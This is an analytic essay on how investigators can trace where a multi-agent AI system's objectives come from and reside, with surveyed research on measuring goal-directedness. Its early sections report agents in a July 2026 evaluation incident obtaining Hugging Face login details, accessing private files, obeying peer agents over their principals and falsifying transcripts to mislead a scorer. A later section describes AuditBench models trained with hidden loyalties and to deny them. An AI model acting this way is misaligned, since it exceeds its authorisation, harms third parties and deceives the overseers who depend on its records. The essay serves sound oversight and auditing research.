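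On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar evaluation. It asked on the board whether anyone had login details. A day later, agent 38148c found some that worked and posted them. OpenAI dates the find to 09:41 UTC on 10 July, which agrees with the investigators' estimate. However, OpenAI counts 14 sets of working login details, while the investigators mention two.

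The links in this chain rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Link | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told PHASEONE10841 to exploit one program through one flaw | The instructions in the transcripts | Log |
| The agent decided that this was impossible | What it wrote before asking for help | Written reasoning |
| It asked other agents for ideas, and later for login details | Its posts on the board | Log |
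| It wanted the dataset in order to understand the scorer | What many agents were writing at the time | Investigators' judgement |
| 38148c found login details and posted them | Its actions and its post | Log |
| An agent called MARB051 had given 38148c this assignment | 38148c wrote that it had to report to "MARB" | Judgement based on written reasoning |
| The assignment went back to PHASEONE10841's request | The request came first and matched the task | Investigators' judgement |

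The logs are better evidence of what each agent did than of why. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues paraphrase, PHASEONE10841 considered asking for login details but did not mention the scorer. Wijk and colleagues identify MARB051 only as the likely source of the assignment. They added this episode after leaving OpenAI's offices, so they could not go back and check.

A matching request is weak evidence of where an assignment came from, because instances with the same weights may have the same idea independently. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and another created one about five hours later to deal with the overcrowded list. The investigators believe the second agent had not copied the first. The earliest clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected a mailbox and wrote that it would use the same convention. MARB051 might likewise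 have wanted login details without reading PHASEONE10841's request.

The agents' own views on where ideas came from were also unreliable. PHASEONE10841's posts had prompted many other agents to send messages, but when the messages began to appear on the board, the agent concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

OpenAI's instructions ruled out what the agents went on to do, but the warning in them that other approaches would fail probably helped shape the goal. Without that warning and the paper, more agents might have submitted their flags and stopped. A tool that linked the task to the instructions would correctly show causal influence, but a reader could easily take the link to mean that OpenAI had asked for the attack.

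### Instructions from peers

An assignment on the board could be traced back to the agent that posted it, but no person had given that agent permission to enter Hugging Face's systems or to send other agents there. Some agents recognised this, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Agents still often treated the board as an authority. One of them gained access to an email account, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be a form of manipulation. By its own account, the first agent dropped the plan because of the veto, even though the veto had no more authority than the assignments did.

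Other messages persuaded agents to act against the task that OpenAI had given them. Some experiments could reveal how the evaluation worked but would probably cause the agent that ran them to fail. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to run one, then tried to put it off by two hours. Another agent pressed KAM1196A to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

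It could even be unclear who had sent an assignment, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted as another, agents began signing messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not that the sender had the right to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

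### Three accounts of motive

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to obtain answers. Its evidence includes what agents asked for and took. On 8 July, agents posted requests for evaluation material on Hugging Face. They later downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Logs can show that agents copied these files, but not why. A record of an earlier attempt might contain an answer, or it might help an agent work out how the scorer judged it.

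Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. They had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers, on the morning of 11 July, and list the reasons each agent had written down:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
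| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of these agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail and think the two motives were often hard to separate. The course of events is better evidence for the investigators' view. Agents on the board already knew how to produce flags, and many were sure their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would not have solved the problem they believed they had.

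The table also shows that few agents joined because another agent had told them to. For about three-quarters of the agents, the model found no assignment or division of labour among their reasons. Many seem to have seen what others were doing and chosen their own part. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack wrote that it had a large budget left and could help the "broader ecosystem". Another noted that its task did not include helping other agents, but thought that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair. In such cases, there may be no instruction for a tracing tool to find.

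OpenAI's third explanation is that the agents formed a habit in training. When the company reviewed earlier training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had communicated through improvised channels and training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training that rewarded cooperation through an official teamwork tool. One of its researchers suggested to the investigators that similar training could explain why agents followed each other's requests.

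This account fits the timing, since agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. But a trend within one run does not establish its cause. OpenAI does not report training a similar model without the rewards for improvised communication, which would be a stronger test. It did run a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. With ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that training alone did not determine the outcome, although the test changed the software and the prompt together, so it cannot separate their effects.

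The three accounts can all be partly true because they explain different things. An agent might have looked for the scorer's code because of a mistaken belief about its task, and might have trusted messages from strangers because of its training. The two reports are also not fully independent, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

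### Agents that declined

At least one agent refused to take part after it came across datasets that another agent had apparently uploaded for the attack, which it described as malicious activity. A second agent kept using stolen login details but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Most agents that expressed doubts carried on. One gave its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

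Wijk and colleagues do not say how many agents refused. Fewer than 10% of the 533 established agents stayed out of the attack, but some of them may have been busy with their own tasks. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

The agents that held back had also been in contact with the board, so a graph of what each agent read could look much the same for one that joined and one that refused. Finding out why they acted differently would again require replays, which need access to the model.

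### Falsified transcripts as evidence

Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set, so the links in the chain above that rest on logs depend on the logged actions having taken place. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests and probably did not change the overall story. But the model that searched for them missed some, including a test in the transcript of PHASEONE10841, where the chain begins. That test came after the request for login details.

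The agents in this incident may have falsified their written reasoning less than the record of their actions, although investigators would normally trust a log of actions more than an agent's explanation of them. The agents wanted to mislead an automatic scorer that they thought would check their actions, and they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought and found none. The written reasoning can still be wrong about what caused a decision.

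Comparing separate records reduces the risk. A message could appear in the board's storage, its author's transcript and a reader's transcript, and an agent that altered one would not automatically have altered the others. But OpenAI copied the storage on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them change it. The investigators think such changes are unlikely but cannot exclude them.

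The best check came from Hugging Face, whose records OpenAI did not control. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and it sent those details to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. These findings are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but they have no bearing on whether MARB051 gave 38148c its task.

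## What it would mean to locate a system's objective

Even a complete record of how a task reached an agent would not show what keeps the agent working on it. Suppose a landlord writes a letter asking a caretaker to clear the gutters, then forgets about it. The caretaker still has the letter, so anyone who wants to stop the work has to talk to the caretaker.

A goal in a system of agents has an *origin*, which is where it came from, and a *location*, which is the part someone would have to change now to give the system a different goal. These can become different during a single run. For example, once the orchestrator has copied Bob's name from a document into its notes, deleting the line about Bob from the document will no longer redirect the system.

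An agent's goal can also change while it works. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, gave models a goal in the system prompt and then had them work towards a different one, in runs of up to about 140,000 tokens. The longer they spent on the second goal, the more their stated goals departed from the system prompt. Some stated a mixture of the two, such as building a share portfolio that was both profitable and low in emissions. An investigator who read only the system prompt would have misidentified the agent's goal in such a run.

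### Candidate locations

The user's request is the simplest candidate, but it does not account for everything the system does. The same orchestrator can summarise sales in one run and book a flight in the next, and the main difference between the runs is what the user typed. In the sales example, however, the system sent the summary to compliance and Bob, although the request mentions neither.

The orchestrator's context is a better candidate, because a request can affect a model only through the model's context. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to care about privacy. A stored privacy policy affects the agent's next action only if it is also in the agent's current state, for instance in its system prompt or a retrieved document. By this standard, the goal is no longer located in a request that has dropped out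 of the context, though the request is still part of the goal's history.

The operator's prompts and code outlast any one context. Every new orchestrator starts with the standing instruction about compliance, whoever the user is. Code can even contain a goal that no model has read. If a program keeps restarting the orchestrator until the mail server confirms delivery, the system will keep trying to deliver the summary even if each orchestrator gives up.

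The argument for locating the objective in the weights is that text does nothing until a model interprets it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an agent's behaviour as the joint result of its weights and its *scaffold*, the software and text around the model. The weights affect how the model interprets "summarise" and what it adds without being asked. Instances that share weights can also share a tendency without exchanging any messages.

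A goal might instead belong to the system as a whole. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor picks actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Together they pursue the reward, although neither part aims at it. Similarly, a drafter might aim only at clear prose and a checker only at finding wrong figures, while the system as a whole produces accurate summaries. In the July 2026 incident, so many agents had the goal of learning about the scorer that removing any one of them would probably not have ended the attack.

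*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that a group's objectives *supervene* on those of its members, which means that the group's objectives cannot change unless at least one member's objectives change.

The remaining possibility is that the objective has no definite location, because it is only a description that helps people predict what the system will do.

### Swapping the parts

An investigator can test these candidates by replacing one part of the system and seeing what the system then pursues. Ablation, by contrast, tests which input produced a task in the past. In the invented results below, the orchestrator has read the document and written notes listing all three recipients, but has not yet briefed the sender.

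| What the investigator changes | Whom the system then tries to reach |
|---|---|
| Deletes the line about Bob from the stored document | Alice, compliance, Bob |
| Replaces the sender with a fresh instance | Alice, compliance, Bob |
| Restarts the orchestrator from its notes | Alice, compliance, Bob |
| Restarts it from notes without Bob's name | Alice, compliance |
| Has the user ask for Carol instead of Alice | Carol, compliance, Bob |
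| Removes compliance from the system prompt and the notes, then restarts | Alice, compliance, Bob |
| Does the same and also changes the model | Alice, Bob |

These results indicate that Bob's name came from the document but is now in the notes. No part of the goal is in the sender at this point, since a fresh instance works just as well. The user can still redirect the delivery to Alice. Compliance kept getting its copy after the investigator removed every instruction to send one, and stopped getting it only when the model changed, so the tendency to copy compliance in seems to have come from the model.

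Each of these tests can mislead. The restart test works only if the notes are complete. If they contain "send the summary" but not Alice's name, the new orchestrator will have lost part of the goal, even though the log still contains it. Swapping the model can mislead because the new model may also copy in the compliance team if it was trained on similar office correspondence. The habit would then survive the swap, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that it was not in the weights.

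The investigator also has to test the new model inside the same system. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent, because a scaffold changes the model's inputs, outputs, interactions and how it processes information. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, but the test is easy enough to run in the full system.

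The last column of the table also depends on the investigator being able to tell what the system is trying to do. An orchestrator that puts Bob's name in a brief may be trying to get the summary to Bob, or it may just be copying a list.

### Finding agents by changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to tell the difference. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is the right size to reduce the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

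Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

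The mouse would also respond to a change in the ice, such as one that made the mouse slip most of the time. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position or the cheese, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn tests like these into an algorithm that changes one variable at a time, records which others respond, and labels some variables as decisions and others as *utilities*, the things the decisions are for.

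### Testing the sales system

In the sales system, the investigator could block email to Alice, leave a chat tool working, and let the orchestrator see that the email bounced. If the orchestrator then sends the summary by chat, its choice depends on whether the summary reaches her. If it reports success and stops, it was only carrying out the step of emailing her.

The same test would help with Bob. If an email to him bounces and the orchestrator looks for another way to reach him, it has adopted getting the summary to Bob as a goal. If it ignores the bounce, it probably just copied his name. Neither result would show that the name came from the document, because the test concerns what the orchestrator pursues now.

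Suppose Alice needs the summary to approve a budget. To test whether the orchestrator is pursuing delivery as an end or only as a means to that approval, the investigator tells it that the budget will go through whether or not Alice reads the summary, and then blocks her email. If the orchestrator still looks for another way to reach her, it is pursuing delivery for its own sake, or at least for some reason other than the budget.

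Whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether the investigator includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. Similarly, the operator's standing instruction stores a goal in the prompt but does not adapt by itself. If the compliance department moved to a new address, the instruction would stay the same until a member of staff edited it.

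Kenton and colleagues also say that a trained program is generally not an agent on its own, because its policy no longer changes after training. An orchestrator's weights are fixed too, but it can read a bounce message and change its plan, so it seems reasonable to count it as an agent whenever its context includes information about the changed consequences. Someone could object that it is only following a fixed rule, learned in training, for responding to bounce messages, and that the change of plan should be attributed to the training process.

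Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm gives the correct answer under five assumptions, but a system of language models could violate all five.

| Assumption | How the sales system might break it |
|---|---|
| Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent | The orchestrator and the sender both work towards delivery to Alice |
| Every agent responds to every change in the way that is best for its utility | A model overlooks the bounce message |
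| An agent with several equally good options always picks the same one | Models choose partly at random |
| Only decisions adapt to their own consequences | A spam filter that is still learning adapts too |
| The experimenter can make any variable respond to its causes in any way | Nobody can control how Alice responds to an email |

Violating the first assumption causes the most serious problem for locating a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a human and a robot with the same utility, and their algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would probably do the same with an orchestrator and subagents that all work towards delivery.

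The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the model of the system leaves out a utility but includes one of its causes, the algorithm labels the cause as the utility. For example, an investigator who recorded whether the email tool reported success, but not whether Alice got the summary, might conclude that the system's goal was to make the tool report success. Similarly, if the model leaves out a decision, such as the orchestrator's choice of recipients, the sender's email could look like the decision.

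### When a group counts as one agent

The actor-critic system shows that two descriptions of one system can both be right. With every variable included, the algorithm finds two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility. With the critic left out, it finds one agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simpler one is valid for a one-step version of the system. Their test is to make a change in the detailed description, translate it into the simpler one, and check that both predict the same behaviour. If they agree for every change the translation covers, treating the group as a single agent loses nothing the simpler description was meant to predict.

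Two subagents can share a goal and still fail this test. Suppose each writes half of a report and both want the halves to use the same currency. The report is worth 2 if both use euros, 1 if both use dollars, and nothing if they use different currencies. Once both have started in dollars, neither can improve the report by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent writing both halves would have chosen euros. Jørgensen and colleagues use a pair of agents with these payoffs to show that whether the pair counts as one agent depends on how its members reason. It would count as one if each member chose what would be best assuming that the other went along.

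They also simulated 1,000 citizens across five countries, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a forecast that assumed nothing would change.

| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Payments give citizens a reason to state their true preferences, and the country maximises the total | 95.0% lower |
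| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| One random citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The first result is almost guaranteed, because the researchers gave the countries the same form of utility as the citizens. The contrast with the random citizen is more useful. If a system's behaviour depends on which document an agent happens to open first, there may be no single objective that predicts it well, even though each agent has a clear task.

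Treating a group as an agent is also too easy without some restriction. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as a perfect agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally. They therefore count something as a *non-trivial* agent only if its behaviour changes in response to changes elsewhere. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever adapts.

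### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is goal-directed towards an objective *U* to the extent that the hypothesis "it is pursuing *U*" predicts its decisions better than random guessing does. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | what the agent observed) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

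Here π is the system's actual behaviour, *D* is a decision and n_D is the number of options in it. E_π is an average over what the system actually does. Each *m* predicts what an agent pursuing *U* would do. Since an agent can pursue a goal badly, there is an *m* for every level of success, and each is as random as its level allows. The formula uses the *m* that best predicts π.

Suppose that in half of all runs the user asks the system to email Alice, and in the other half Carol. The system emails the right person 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the right person a probability of 0.9, so the score is

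0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.37

A system that always got it right would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a system that chose at random would score 0.

This calculation treats the goal as "email whoever the user named". If the investigator ignores the request and looks only at who got the email, Alice and Carol each get half of the emails, so no fixed preference between them helps predict the recipient, and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues likewise point out that a measure fully captures the goal-directedness of agents that take instructions only if it includes the instruction. For such a system, the request is part of the goal's description even if the system has already copied it elsewhere.

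MEG has several limits. A system that always does the opposite of what a goal requires gets the same score as one that always achieves it. An easy goal gives a lower score, because many systems would achieve it by accident. The score also depends on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough set of goals, any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. Computing the score requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, so old logs are not enough. The score measures how well a goal fits the behaviour, so it would be the same whether the goal was in a prompt or in the weights.

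A low score might also mean that the system tried and failed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers estimated its measuring ability by asking it only to measure a block. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres and full use of that ability would give 18, a model whose towers averaged 17 would have a GD of 2/3.

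None of the eight models was fully goal-directed on every task. All of them measured a block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. A prompt that encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and worked alone, without an agent scaffold, so the scores are weak evidence about current multi-agent systems.

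The models ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. If they are right, the prompt can determine which goal a system pursues while the weights determine how hard it tries. Their tests cover only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model may have acquired in training.

Another approach is to look for the goal inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to test whether information about the goal is present before and after the model reasons. A successful probe would show where some of that information is during a run, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

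### Whether an objective needs an address

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. An observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, if these predictions succeed, the observer is justified in attributing the goal. An observer who assumes that the system wants Alice to have the summary may correctly predict that it will send a chat message after an email bounces, even if no single component contains that goal. Asking where the goal is located would then be a mistake, because the goal is a pattern in what the whole system does.

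Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because the same behaviour fits many goals. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The sales system may be trying to email Alice, to keep her informed, or to finish the job as quickly as possible, and a run in which the first email arrives fits all three.

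Their other main argument concerns agents that respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and that depends in turn on what the other expects it to do. The calculations soon become impractical, and the shortcuts that make them manageable build in assumptions about what the mice want.

The second argument shows only that goals are hard to measure in a system of agents, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failed measurement is not evidence of absence. The first is harder to answer, because no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative goal, but an investigator rarely needs to rule them all out. Bouncing the email can distinguish "send an email to Alice" from "keep Alice informed", and if that distinction is the one that matters for fixing the system, the investigator can leave the others unresolved.

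Interventions are also of practical use even if the goal is only a pattern, as Dennett's view suggests, because some changes to the system will change the pattern and others will not. If an engineer deletes the standing instruction and the system stops sending copies to compliance, the engineer has learned what to edit.

The change has to redirect the system, though, not just disrupt it. Unplugging the mail server would stop the emails to Alice, but that wouldn't mean the server held the goal. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar problem with an earlier proposal to identify agents by whether someone can redirect them, since changing almost anything in a system changes its results. A better sign is that the system pursues a new goal as competently as the old one. Replacing "Alice" with "Carol" in the orchestrator's notes would pass this test.

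More than one part of the system can pass this test. An engineer could get the summary sent to Carol by editing the request, the notes or the sender's brief, or by training the model to prefer her. Editing the brief affects one subagent, editing the operator's prompt affects every later run of the product, and retraining affects every product that uses the new weights. So the answer to "where is the objective?" may depend on whether someone wants to correct today's email or prevent the same mistake next month.

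### A goal that no instruction contains

The weights are the hardest of these locations to check, because nobody can read a goal in them the way they can in a prompt. To build test cases for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

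An orchestrator model with a secret loyalty to a country might favour that country's suppliers when telling a subagent which companies to research. Because the loyalty came from training, it would not appear as a source in the trace, the provenance graph or the permission records. The orchestrator would also deny it if asked. Giving the same request to a different model might reveal the loyalty, if the preference for those suppliers then disappeared.

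To find such behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator agent with a set of auditing tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model being audited. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and models that had been better trained not to confess were harder to audit. Behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than implanted ones.

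An auditor who finds the hidden loyalty in the model would not know which training examples produced it unless the developer had kept the training data and could test what happens without parts of it. In the sales run, by contrast, an investigator could trace Bob's name to a line in a document even after the goal had moved into the orchestrator's notes.
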